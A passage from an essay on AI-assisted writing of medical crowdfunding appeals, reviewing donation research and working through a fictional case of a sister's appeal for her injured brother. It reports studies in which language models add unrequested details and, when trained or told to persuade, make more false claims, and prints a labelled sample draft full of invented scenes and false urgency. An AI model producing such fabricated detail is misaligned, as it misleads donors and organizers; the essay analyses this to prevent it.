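| Read a lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Answered questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Did arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Another study combined the two letters. People gave $2.38 for Rokia's story alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone, and only $1.43 for both together.

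Small and colleagues think that sympathy for one person comes quickly and that careful thought weakens it, while statistics produce too little sympathy for thought to weaken. Solving a few arithmetic problems was enough to halve what people gave to a named child. If the researchers' explanation is right, this is good evidence that such appeals work partly by bypassing reason. It doesn't show that people give too much to named children, because, as the researchers say, there is no correct amount to give. The first study also casts some doubt on the explanation, since people who read about Rokia didn't report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures.

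Later research has mostly failed to find the effect. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 studies found a correlation of only 0.05, so whether the victim was identifiable explained about 0.25% of the variation. The effect seemed reliable mainly in particular conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photo of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the need. One of the largest studies, with 12,802 participants, found almost no effect (r = 0.004).

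FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia research, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and classes it as failed. Their best estimate of the effect was zero. The effect could have explained at most 0.3% of the variation in their data, compared with about 6% in the first Rokia study. They also reanalyzed the studies from the 2016 meta-analysis and found signs that positive results were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they put the average correlation at 0.002.

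A separate study of 1,835 Americans repeated a related experiment by Kogut and Ritov about sick children who needed an expensive drug. People were willing to give about the same whether there was one child or eight, and whether or not they saw names and pictures. The donations were hypothetical, so the study is weaker evidence about real giving.

Research on the number of victims has been more favorable. *Helping one or helping many?* combined 95 samples totaling 13,259 people and found that people help less as the group in need gets larger. It compared one person with many, not a named person with statistics, and the same preference for publishing positive results may have inflated the effect.

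An assistant can freely use the patient's name in a medical crowdfunding appeal. The campaign really is for one person, so naming her is accurate even if it also takes advantage of a bias. A charity could describe everyone it helps, but it can also focus on one real and fairly typical case, as long as readers know where the money goes.

The Rokia letter didn't meet that condition. Its description of her, which came from Save the Children's website, began "Any money that you donate will go to Rokia". But participants also read that their donations would relieve a food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, and Rokia's country, Mali, is in neither place. The donations went to Save the Children. An assistant trained on thousands of letters like this one could easily repeat the promise. It should write "children like Rokia" unless the charity passes each gift on to the child in the letter.

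### Sadness, then caring

*Building Persuasive Stories with Emotion Sequences* (Knight, Liu and Kornish, 2025) has the most useful evidence on how sad an appeal should be. This Marketing Science Institute working paper covers 14,114 GoFundMe medical campaigns with stories of 100 to 250 words. Software labeled each half of every story as sad, fearful, caring or emotionally neutral, and a half could have more than one label. The researchers then compared what share of its goal each campaign had raised, controlling for the size of the goal, story length, time online and how positive the language was.

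Sadness across the whole text made no difference, but campaigns with caring language raised about a third more of their goals than those without it. The order also mattered, as shown in these figures converted from the paper's estimates.

| First half | Second half | Difference in the share of the goal raised |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | Caring | +23% |
| Sad | Neutral | +15% |
| Caring | Caring | +14% |
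| Sad | Sad | no clear difference |
| Neutral | Neutral | −18% |
| Neutral | Fearful | −65% |

The dramatic result in the last row comes from very few stories. Only about 35 in the whole sample had a fearful second half, and even fewer of those began neutrally. Knight and colleagues also point out that people may write a fearful ending because they already expect to fail. Similarly, people who end on a caring note may have more friends who look after them and would have donated anyway.

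To separate the writing from the circumstances, the researchers had 40 of the stories rewritten to follow four of these patterns, ten stories for each. Readers found the stories that moved from sadness to caring more persuasive than the originals. Rewriting stories without instructions about emotion made no difference. Moving from sadness to a neutral ending didn't help, despite the 15% gain in the table. Moving from neutral to fearful did help, despite the 65% loss in the table. Of these patterns, Knight and colleagues regard only sadness followed by caring as well supported by both methods.

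Ordinary people generally failed to make the stories more persuasive on their own, which the researchers attributed to a lack of writing skill. The successful rewrites came from people who started with a GPT-4 draft, and a research assistant then chose the best of about two versions of each story. This suggests organizers may need help to follow even simple advice about structure. But readers only rated the stories, and as the research on petitions showed, people's opinions of a text can be a poor guide to what they do.

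In a follow-up, almost all of the improvement came from readers identifying more with the person in the story. Identifying with a sick person is a fairly good way to understand her situation. It can make a reader's judgment better informed, even though Liu's remark in University of Colorado Boulder's *Science behind successful holiday fundraising stories* (2025) that emotional storytelling "reaches where reason sometimes can't" sounds like an admission of bypassing reason.

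For the leukemia appeal, the assistant could start with the diagnosis and the weeks in the hospital, then end with the people caring for the patient and what donations would let them do. If the organizer wants sadness throughout, the assistant can write it that way but should mention that a warmer ending might work better.

A caring ending to an appeal is misleading if it promises a recovery that nobody expects. Askell and Carlsmith give the similar example of someone who asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness. Claude shouldn't say that nothing could have been done, but it can choose to emphasize kind things, such as how their grief reflects their love. Likewise, an appeal for a dying patient can end with her brother moving in to look after her, without suggesting that she will get better.

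### Urgency and gratitude

Urgency, if it works, gives people a reason not to put off a donation they might otherwise forget. Readers need to know about a real deadline, such as a hospital deposit due a week before the operation on March 3, so the assistant should put it near the top. An invented deadline is a false statement, and even a real one can mislead if the appeal implies that late donations are useless when the family will be paying the bill for years.

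A long illness makes urgency harder to use honestly. An organizer may feel they have to announce a new emergency in every update, and friends who gave after the first "last chance" appeal will feel foolish when they read the fourth. The assistant can describe what has changed since the previous update and what the family needs now. If nothing is urgent this month, the organizer can say so and still ask for money.

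Thanking people is the gentlest of these techniques. It shows them that their help matters, and it may encourage those who have already given to share the page. It probably does little to make an appeal stand out, since most cancer campaigns already include it. But people may also deserve thanks for more than money. Berliner told the Simpson Center that emotional support may be the most tangible benefit of campaigns that raise very little.

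Thanks can still put pressure on people. "Thank you in advance for your donation" treats an undecided reader as though they had agreed, which is worse in a message to one person than on a public page. The assistant should also avoid making promises on a sick person's behalf. If an appeal offers that the patient will write to every donor, she may have to write 140 cards while she recovers.

### Guilt

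A guilt appeal makes readers feel that not giving would be wrong, so that they give to relieve the guilt. AI systems seem able to cause this feeling, since AI-written guilt appeals made readers feel guiltier in a Clemson University experiment with 498 people. But readers who feel guilty may not donate, because they can also relieve their guilt by closing the page.

Highly emotional appeals may well put donors off. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Guilt* (2019) describes a study that showed 250 British consumers one-minute video ads about child hunger and childhood cancer, and says the lesson is that donors are wary of high-emotion appeals. George Mason University's *Nonprofits are in trouble. Could more sensitive chatbots be the answer?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which researchers built a Facebook Messenger chatbot for a women's health organization in Minneapolis and randomly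 varied how emotional its replies were. It reports that more people dropped out when the replies went from moderately to extremely emotional. The chatbot wasn't using guilt in particular, and leaving a chat is different from turning down a sick friend's appeal, but the result suggests that more emotion isn't always better.

Even if appeals to guilt raised more money, they would usually fail the accuracy test. Guilt is the right feeling for someone who has done wrong, and a colleague who doesn't donate to a medical campaign has normally done nothing wrong. They may have given to someone else last week or be behind on their rent. "How can you sit there and do nothing?" accuses them of something the organizer doesn't know to be true.

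Some philosophers would reply that well-off people act wrongly by spending money on luxuries when it could have saved a life. If so, some readers are right to feel guilty. But by the same argument, those readers should give wherever their money saves the most lives, which is rarely a friend's hospital bill in a rich country. So the argument can't justify making them feel guilty about ignoring a particular crowdfunding page.

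An assistant can leave out accusations and keep facts that might make someone uncomfortable. If it's true, "Without another $900 by Friday, we will lose the apartment" should stay in, even though it may make some readers feel guilty. The assistant should leave out "Our family will lose its home because people didn't care enough." If an organizer insists on that sentence, the assistant can explain that it blames people who may have good reasons not to give, and that it could drive away friends the family will need later. For messages to individuals, the assistant might also suggest adding "please don't feel you have to give." This makes it easier to refuse, so friends who don't give may find it easier to stay in touch.

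### Showing that someone deserves help

Many people who write appeals try to show that the patient is a good person who isn't to blame for the illness. They mention that she has always worked, never asks for anything and has cared for everyone else. Some of this is natural, since people who love a patient want to say what she is like. It may also help raise money if donors are less willing to give to patients they blame, as researchers suspected with diabetes.

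Whether people give less help to those they blame may depend on how carefully they think. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and others (2002), in which participants decided whether patients who had caught AIDS in different ways should get subsidized drugs. When participants were distracted, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they considered blameworthy. When they could give the task their full attention, liberals helped those patients as much as the others, while conservatives still helped them less. So for a patient with an illness that people look down on, an appeal that gets readers to think might do better, at least with some readers, than one that only tries to move them.

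An assistant could therefore help a patient with diabetes by explaining how the disease damages the eyes and what the laser treatment costs, so that readers have something to consider besides her weight. If she has type 1 diabetes, it could truthfully add that diet didn't cause it, which would correct a mistake many readers make. But this also suggests that people with type 2 are to blame for theirs. The assistant shouldn't make that comparison explicit by writing that she is "not like those who brought it on themselves", because patients with type 2 need their sight just as much.

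Having to prove that you deserve help is a burden even when everything you write is true. Berliner and Kenworthy noticed that organizers often apologize for asking, writing that they are embarrassed or that they wouldn't do this if they had anywhere else to turn. Alan Regenberg, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, told the Simpson Center that making people compete over how deserving their story is is "a tragedy in itself". An assistant can't change the system that makes people do this, but it shouldn't add to the burden by inserting an apology the organizer didn't write. If she wrote one herself, it can ask whether she wants to keep it. Some organizers will, because that's how they talk to their friends.

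Ethan Austin, who founded the crowdfunding site GiveForward, has advised organizers to stay upbeat and use photos in which they look healthy and are enjoying life. Some patients will find this easier on their pride than making the appeal as heartbreaking as possible. But someone in constant pain may find it humiliating to have to look happy to get help. The assistant should ask the patient how she wants to come across, rather than deciding for her whether to portray her as a brave fighter or a helpless victim.

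A personal appeal usually has room for a sentence or two criticizing the health system, though Kenworthy complains that it leaves none. "Her insurer has refused to cover the drug twice, and we are appealing" is relevant because it explains why a working person with insurance needs donors' money. It also means the patient no longer has to seem exceptionally good to justify needing help.

### Pity and dignity

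Critics of charity advertising have long argued that pictures of starving or weeping children reduce the children to the worst moment of their lives, present whole countries as helpless and cast the donor as the rescuer. The Rokia letter is open to all these criticisms. It describes Rokia as "desperately poor" and facing starvation, then tells readers that their gift will change her life. A patient whose page shows her only with a tube in her nose might object for the same reasons, and also because her colleagues will remember that picture when she comes back to work.

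The usual defense of pitying appeals is that they raise money, and that a hungry child would choose food over a dignified photo. Small and colleagues argue more carefully that focusing on one victim may send money to the wrong places, but that people might give less overall without such appeals. This is reasonable if the appeals do raise more money. But the later studies found almost no benefit from identifying a victim, and Knight and colleagues found none from sadness alone, so a charity or family that chooses a more dignified appeal may lose very little. None of these studies directly compared pitying photos with dignified ones, so this could be wrong for photos.

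Even a family that expects pity to work can decide that it isn't worth exposing the patient this way. The patient is the best judge of this if she is well enough to say. The assistant can show her, or ask the organizer to show her, the two or three most exposing sentences in the draft and offer a milder version of each. For example, "she can't keep food down and has lost forty pounds" could become "the treatment has made it hard for her to eat". Readers would still understand that she is very ill.

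The table applies these judgments to requests an assistant is likely to get. Anything in the middle column should come from the organizer's notes or answers, and details about the patient's body or past also need her agreement.

| Technique | Use freely | Use if the facts support it | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | The patient's first name and her relationship to the organizer | One real, typical case in a charity's letter | Saying that a gift goes to one child when it goes into a general fund |
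| Sadness, then caring | Bad news first, and the people who are helping last | Scenes of distress, and hope of recovery that her doctors share | Invented scenes, or a hopeful ending for a patient who is dying |
| Urgency | A clear request to give or share | A due date and what happens if the family misses it | Made-up deadlines, or a new "last chance" in every update |
| Gratitude | Thanks to everyone who gives, shares or reads | Thanks to particular people for what they have done | Thanking someone for a gift they haven't agreed to make |
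| Guilt | Telling friends that they don't have to give | Hard facts about what the family will lose without the money | Blaming readers for the illness, the debt or a possible death |
| Deservingness | What the patient is like, in the words of people who know her | Her work history, the insurer's refusal, or a correction of a common mistake about her illness | Comparisons with "less deserving" patients, or apologies that nobody asked for |

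## Keeping a persuasive appeal true

An honest organizer can end up with a misleading appeal without telling a single lie. A moving story needs details, and when the notes don't contain enough of them, an assistant may supply its own. In this fictional case, a woman named Renee gives an assistant these notes:

> My brother Paul fell off a ladder at home in October and shattered his ankle. They put a plate in it. The surgery was $18,400 and insurance paid $11,000. He's a roofer, so he's not earning. He sleeps on the couch because he can't do the stairs. The surgeon says he should be able to climb again, but maybe not till spring, and he might need a second operation. He has a little girl, Maddie. He hates asking for help, but he says I can post this and mention her. Make it the most heartbreaking version possible.

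A careless assistant might write this:

> Paul, 41, may never work again. In October a terrible fall shattered his ankle, and with it the life he had built for his daughter. Doctors fought to save his leg. Maddie, six, has started leaving the coins from her piggy bank on his pillow. Now the hospital is demanding $18,400, and we have only days left to find it. Paul has nowhere else to turn. Please help us reach $18,400, so that Maddie can have her father back.

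### Where the draft goes wrong

The draft invents the ages and the piggy bank. The ages do little harm if they are close, but readers will probably remember the coins most, and some will give because of them. Friends who know Maddie may ask about the coins. The draft also leaves out the best true detail in the notes, which is that a man who climbs roofs for a living can't get up his own stairs.

The surgeon expects Paul to climb again, perhaps by spring. Most readers will take "may never work again" to mean that a lasting disability is likely, though the phrase is hard to call a lie because he might need a second operation. "Doctors fought to save his leg" implies that he nearly lost the leg, when he had a plate put in his ankle.

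Renee mentioned no deadline, so "only days left" is false urgency. The last line is also misleading, though less obviously, because Paul has already had the operation. Donations will pay off a debt and won't affect whether Maddie gets "her father back".

The draft also omits the $11,000 from the insurer. A more careful writer could mislead readers just as badly by writing only the true sentence "Paul's surgery cost $18,400" and letting them assume he owes all of it. Likewise, if a benefit supper had already raised $3,000 toward the bill, an appeal that didn't mention it would be asking people to pay that part twice.

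Finally, the goal is two and a half times the $7,400 left on the bill. If the campaign reached it, the family would have $11,000 with no stated purpose. A true goal could still be higher than $7,400, because Paul is also losing wages, and many organizers ask for less than they need. Renee could ask for more if the appeal said that the rest was for rent.

### What assistants change when they rewrite

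Recent experiments suggest that errors like these are common enough to plan for. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had an AI retell 1,000 cases from medical exam questions the way patients might, with money worries or family customs mixed in. They then told other models to turn these accounts back into clinical summaries, keeping every symptom, number and date and adding nothing.

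The summaries still added details that the patients hadn't given. About a third (34%) gave a numerical age that the patient's account didn't, and half of those ages were off by eight years or more. A vital sign, lab value or dose that the patient had never mentioned appeared in 29% of the summaries of accounts about money worries, 19% of those about family and tradition, and 8% of those already written in a clinical style. The summaries of the patients' accounts also left out 16% to 19% of the facts.

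Singh and colleagues think the models were adding what a clinical summary "should" contain. If so, an assistant that writes appeals may add what appeals usually contain, such as a tearful child and a deadline. This is an inference, and the study used small open models, much weaker than the assistants most people now use. The best model invented medical values in 5% of summaries and the worst in 39%. The comparison between styles is still worrying, because organizers seldom write in a clinical style.

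Stronger models seem to preserve the general meaning of a story fairly well. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of speech. The rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated stories scored about 0.22. But a high score doesn't show that a rewrite kept the facts that matter most in an appeal. Changing $7,400 to $18,400, for example, would barely lower it.

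Some of those rewrites added dramatic emphasis that wasn't in the original. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the overall change in style by 32%. It worked better at preventing additions than at keeping what the models tended to remove, such as contractions, "I" and "my", and causal words like "because". An organizer who asks an assistant to keep her voice may get fewer flourishes, but she should still check that the rewrite explains why things happened.

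Small edits can also make a cautious statement sound certain. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Claude Haiku was supposed to correct only the grammar, but it dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. A similar edit to Renee's notes could turn "might need a second operation" into "needs a second operation".

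Across the essays, the models' edits roughly doubled the amount of emotional language, both positive and negative, although nobody had asked for a more emotional essay. The experts' comments may have prompted some of the changes, and an essay that argues a case gives an editor more room than a list of facts about an ankle. AI doesn't always push writing toward exaggeration. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on an AI were much more likely to write essays that took no side. In these studies, the models changed things the writer hadn't asked them to change.

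### When models learn to win people over

Renee asked for the most heartbreaking rewrite possible, and there is some evidence that pushing AI to be more persuasive makes it less accurate.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience. For each of 1,024 real products, a model wrote competing sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by another AI, chose their favorite. The researchers then retrained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with election messages and with social media posts about news stories. They then had an AI look for false or misleading claims in messages about new products, candidates and stories.

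| Share of messages with false or misleading claims | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on audience comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Election messages, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Election messages, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

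The trained models made more false claims in every row but the last, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. One post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Like Maddie's piggy bank, these errors add specific details that make the message more vivid.

The training also seems to work on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The paper's headline percentages make the loss of accuracy look larger than it was. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is an increase from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while its sales hardly improved, so more misleading pitches didn't always come with more sales.

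Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested real people from the start in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models that was trying to change their minds. They then used AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

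The models were most persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence. This instruction moved people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the others. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so inaccurate claims rose from about two to about ten per conversation.

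Training had a similar but smaller effect. When the researchers had open models choose whichever reply a second AI predicted would be most persuasive, the models moved opinions by another 2.3 points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the study, models that made more claims were more persuasive, but for a given number of claims, more false ones didn't help. Most likely, a model that has to keep making factual claims runs out of good ones and makes false ones instead.

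For a single appeal, that suggests the danger comes from asking for more detail than the notes contain. An assistant with six facts about Paul can write a short, strong appeal, but to fill a page it will need to repeat itself, ask Renee for more, or make things up. The figures don't apply here, because those models were arguing about politics from general knowledge, not editing one person's account. Lies may also be more effective in charity appeals than in politics, since a made-up amputation could well raise money, while a made-up tax statistic may not change anyone's mind.

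El and Zou's result applies even less directly, because nobody retrains an assistant on how much Paul's appeal raises. Renee could do something similar on a small scale by asking for five versions and posting the one that makes her cry, which may be the one with the piggy bank. A platform like GoFundMe could do it on a large scale. It can see which drafts raise money, and its terms allow it to experiment on users and train AI on their content to improve its product. There is no sign that it has trained its fundraising coach to maximize donations. If it does, it should also measure how often the drafts include something the organizer didn't say.

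### What the law and the platform require

In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc.* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court drew a useful distinction between staying silent and misleading people. The case concerned telemarketers who raised money for a Vietnam veterans' charity and kept 85% of what Illinois donors gave. Between 1987 and 1995, they collected about $7.1 million and kept just over $6 million. According to the state, they told people that donations would pay for things like Thanksgiving food baskets and disabled veterans' rent. One woman said they had told her that at least 90% went to veterans.

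The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed Illinois's fraud case against the telemarketers to go ahead. Fundraisers don't commit fraud just by failing to mention their fee, but the First Amendment doesn't protect them if they combine that silence with statements meant to deceive. The Court also noted that Illinois would need clear and convincing evidence that the telemarketers had knowingly said something false about an important fact, had meant to mislead donors, and had succeeded.

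The case was about professionals, and state laws differ, but the same distinction helps with Paul's insurance. If Renee would rather not mention it, "Paul owes $7,400 for his surgery" is true and gives donors the number they need. Leaving out the $11,000 becomes misleading if the appeal also says the hospital is charging $18,400.

Fraud law gives donors little protection against details an assistant invents. If Renee posts the piggy bank story without noticing that the assistant made it up, she probably hasn't committed fraud under the Illinois standard, because she didn't knowingly say anything false. Her excuse would be weaker if a cousin asked about the coins and she still left them in the appeal. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which El and Zou cite in their discussion of misleading sales pitches, bans deceptive practices in commerce, so it fits a paid fundraiser or a platform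 better than a sister trying to pay a hospital bill.

GoFundMe's rules are stricter. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) make organizers promise that everything they post about their fundraiser is "accurate, complete, and clear", including anything an AI wrote. Leaving out the insurance payment seems to make an appeal incomplete, even if every sentence in it is true. Organizers must also say how they will use the money and provide evidence if the company asks. GoFundMe can freeze donations, refund donors or ban the account if it decides someone has broken the rules.

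But GoFundMe tells donors that it isn't responsible for verifying what fundraisers say, and it tells organizers that they are "solely responsible" for the accuracy of AI-written text, including text from its own tools. Its advice page sensibly asks organizers to double-check facts, numbers and personal details, but Renee is a poor person to rely on for this. She is tired, she asked for something heartbreaking, and the false draft reads better than anything she could have written. The assistant still has her notes and can compare every line of the draft with them in seconds, so it should do most of the checking.

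An accurate statement of purpose also protects the family. Under GoFundMe's *Giving Guarantee Policy* (2025), donors have a year to request a refund if they think someone has used the money for anything other than the fundraiser's stated purpose. If Renee raised $18,400 "for Paul's surgery", the last $11,000 would exceed the surgical costs, and donors could request refunds if the family spent it on something else.

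### Tracing every claim to the notes

The assistant has to check its draft against Renee's notes in both directions. First, it looks for words in the notes that support each factual claim in the draft, which catches inventions and exaggerations. Then it looks through the notes for anything a donor would want to know that the draft leaves out, which is the only way to catch the missing insurance payment. Very little of the misleading draft passes this two-way check.

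| Claim in the draft | What Renee said | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| "Paul, 41" and "Maddie, six" | Nothing about ages | Cuts them, since donors don't need them |
| "may never work again" | He should be able to climb again, maybe not until spring, and might need a second operation | Uses the surgeon's view as Renee reported it |
| "Doctors fought to save his leg" | They put a plate in his ankle | Says that |
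| The coins on the pillow | Nothing | Cuts them and asks for a real moment |
| "the hospital is demanding $18,400" | The surgery cost $18,400 and insurance paid $11,000 | Gives both figures and asks what Paul owes now |
| "only days left" | Nothing about a due date | Cuts it and asks when payment is due |
| "nowhere else to turn" | He hates asking for help | Cuts it and asks whether anyone has given money |
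| A goal of $18,400 | $7,400 remains after insurance | Changes the goal to $7,400 |
| "have her father back" | The operation is over | Says that donations will pay the bill |

That leaves four questions for Renee:

- Does the latest bill say that Paul owes $7,400?
- When does he have to pay, and has the hospital offered a payment plan?
- Has anyone already given him money, and what would you do with anything left over?
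- Is there a small moment with Paul or Maddie that has stayed with you?

The first question matters because a patient may owe less than the original price minus what the insurer paid. American hospitals often agree to accept less than their listed price from insurers. The assistant can add that many hospitals reduce bills for people on low incomes, and that Paul should ask about this before anyone donates.

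Suppose Renee replies that the latest bill does say $7,400. The hospital will let Paul pay over two years, starting January 15. His crew collected $600, which went toward November's rent, and any extra money would go toward rent too. Every morning Maddie carries Paul his coffee, because he can't hold a cup while he's on crutches. She spills about half of it, and he tells her it's the best coffee he's ever had.

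### A true version that Renee can post

> My brother Paul climbs roofs for a living. In October he fell off a ladder at home and shattered his ankle, and surgeons put in a plate. He should be able to climb again, but maybe not until spring, and he might need a second operation. For now he can't climb his own stairs, he sleeps on the couch, and he isn't earning. The surgery cost $18,400. Insurance paid $11,000, and Paul owes the other $7,400. The hospital will let him pay over two years, but that's still about $308 a month, starting on January 15. Every morning his daughter Maddie brings him his coffee, because he can't carry a cup on crutches. She spills about half of it, and he tells her it's the best coffee he's ever had. Paul's crew has already given $600, which went toward November's rent. He hates asking for help, so I'm asking for him. We hope to raise $7,400. A gift of $308 would cover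 one month of the bill, and smaller gifts help too. If we raise more than we need, the rest will go toward his rent. Thank you for reading this, and for sharing it if you can.

Renee supplied every fact in this appeal. The assistant contributed the order, the contrast between the roofs and the stairs, and the calculation that $7,400 over 24 months is about $308 a month. The coffee serves the same purpose as the invented coins in the first draft, and nobody who knows the family will have reason to doubt it. The appeal moves from bad news to people looking after Paul, the pattern that Knight and colleagues found readers preferred.

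Being honest about the money probably won't lose Paul much in donations. Among the cancer campaigns that Silver and colleagues studied, those that mentioned insurance raised slightly more than those that didn't. The smaller goal is also unlikely to limit what he raises, since the median American medical campaign raises only about $2,200, which would be 30% of $7,400 but only 12% of $18,400. GoFundMe says that how close a fundraiser is to its goal can affect where it appears in search results, so the honest goal might help strangers find the page.

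GoFundMe also deducts a processing fee from each donation. At the 2.9% it charged in 2020, donations of $7,400 would leave Paul about $215 short. Renee could set the goal at about $7,620 to cover this, as long as the appeal explains the difference.

If Renee finds this version too mild, the assistant can make it sadder by adding more of what really happened. She might remember the phone call from the emergency room, or what Paul said when he saw the bill. If she wants the $18,400 goal back without truthfully saying where the extra money would go, the assistant should decline to write that line and explain that donors would be paying for something the insurer has already covered.

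### What the check can't do

The check only compares the appeal with what Renee said. If she misread the bill, the final draft will pass and still be wrong. If Paul was really on a job when he fell, his employer's insurance might owe the whole amount, and the assistant couldn't tell from her notes. So the assistant shouldn't tell her it has verified the appeal. It can say every claim matches what she told it, and ask her to compare the dollar amounts with the bill before she posts.

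An assistant that checks its own draft may also miss details it invented. Singh and colleagues clearly instructed the models they tested to add nothing, but many still added things. They recommend limiting rewrites to values that appear in the source and keeping the patient's own account visible to the clinician who reads the summary. For an appeal, the assistant could list each name, number, date and medical claim under the draft, next to the words from the notes that support it. Renee could read a list of ten items in a minute, and she is more likely to notice a wrong number there than in a paragraph that makes her cry. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for fundraising appeals.

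Asking more questions would catch more mistakes. The assistant could ask about savings, other insurance, who owned the ladder and the surgeon's exact words. But Renee may give up if it asks too many questions, and then the assistant has in effect refused to help her.

Her original notes contain enough for a true draft without the coffee, the payment plan or the crew's $600, so the assistant can write that draft and put the four questions underneath it. The draft could say that insurance paid $11,000 of the $18,400 and that the family is trying to raise the remaining $7,400. The most important question is whether Paul still owes that amount, because an error there would affect every donor. Answers to the other three would make the appeal fuller and more moving, but she could post it without them.

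## Telling donors that an AI helped

Every fact in Renee's appeal for her brother came from her, but the assistant wrote most of the sentences. Paul's friends will probably assume that she wrote them. If she tells them that the assistant did, they may give less, and the loss could be bigger than any gain from the assistant's help.

### What happens when donors find out

Niu and colleagues tested charity letters written by a person, by an AI, by a person with AI edits, and by an AI with human edits. When participants didn't know where a letter came from, all four kinds increased donations by a similar amount. When they knew an AI had been involved, the increase disappeared, even if the AI had only edited a person's letter. On this evidence, someone who plans to disclose that an AI edited her letter would raise more by sending her original draft.

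Xu (2024), in *When Transparency Is Costly*, found much the same in medical crowdfunding. In a preregistered experiment, 601 people read an appeal written by a person or an AI, and only some were told which. The AI's appeals aroused about as much empathy as the human ones until readers learned who had written them. Xu reports that donations then fell by 22.5%. *To believe or not to believe?* adds that disclosure lowered both cognitive trust (judging someone to be honest and capable) and affective trust (feeling goodwill toward them). It also had 601 participants, so it probably describes the same experiment and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

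In the same project, ChatGPT rewrote more than 900 real GoFundMe stories. The new versions were 37% shorter and 10.5% more emotional, but scored 15.4% lower on a software measure of authenticity. Readers couldn't tell which appeals an AI had worked on, so the label, rather than the prose, seems to have put them off.

Earlier experiments implied that AI help raises donations by 6% to 12%. If disclosing that help then cuts them by 22.5%, the organizer raises 13% to 18% less than she would have with her own unaided draft, or roughly $260 to $360 less on a $2,000 campaign. These figures are very rough because they combine different experiments. But she would gain from disclosed AI help only if the penalty were less than half what Xu found.

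Some of the other evidence is about pictures, and it is weaker than it looks. In *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, Baek, Kim and Kim (2024) showed 180 people a wildlife charity's ad and credited the image either to AI or to a professional wildlife photographer. Participants offered $1.20 of a possible $2 bonus when the credit went to AI and $1.61 when it went to the photographer. Crediting a photographer may itself have raised donations, so this doesn't measure the effect of disclosing AI use compared with saying nothing. The paper also reports standard deviations above $1.30, which are impossible for amounts between $0 and $2 with those averages, so it must contain a mistake. In a cleaner comparison, 226 people rated an ad's credibility at 3.56 out of 7 with an AI label and 4.19 with no label.

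In experiments that Chicago Booth describes, by contrast, participants always knew when a fundraiser was an AI, and they still gave generously when it told the story in the first person. AI messages designed to pass as human did worse. Participants also suspected human fundraisers of more manipulative intent than AI ones. But people may forgive an AI that openly asks for money more easily than a sister who turns out to have had help from one.

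Nearly all of these participants were strangers to the person asking. Paul's friends know that he fell off a ladder, so a label gives them less reason to doubt the appeal. But the label might also disappoint them more, because they expected to hear from Renee. Nobody seems to have tested this on friends.

### Giving a reason

Charities may reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use by explaining why they needed it. The main evidence is Zhao, Zhou and Chen's *AI's Hidden Price* (2026), which MarketSmart's *Revealing AI use can hurt nonprofit results and relationships* summarizes. On Facebook, labeling a charity's image as AI-generated cut clicks by about 25%. In another test, people were less willing to donate when they read that a charity had used AI to write its appeal. They found it less sincere and thought it cared more about financial targets than about helping people. The penalty disappeared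 when the charity explained that it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children".

*Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026), the description of a dataset from Jinan University, reports a similar result. Disclosure made people suspect manipulation, and explaining that AI saved on overhead weakened the effect.

A family can't explain, as a charity can, that using AI saved overhead. Renee could give a reason about Paul instead: "I'm not much of a writer, and I wanted to get this right for Paul." The research has tested only organizations, so her explanation might work better than the charity's or not at all.

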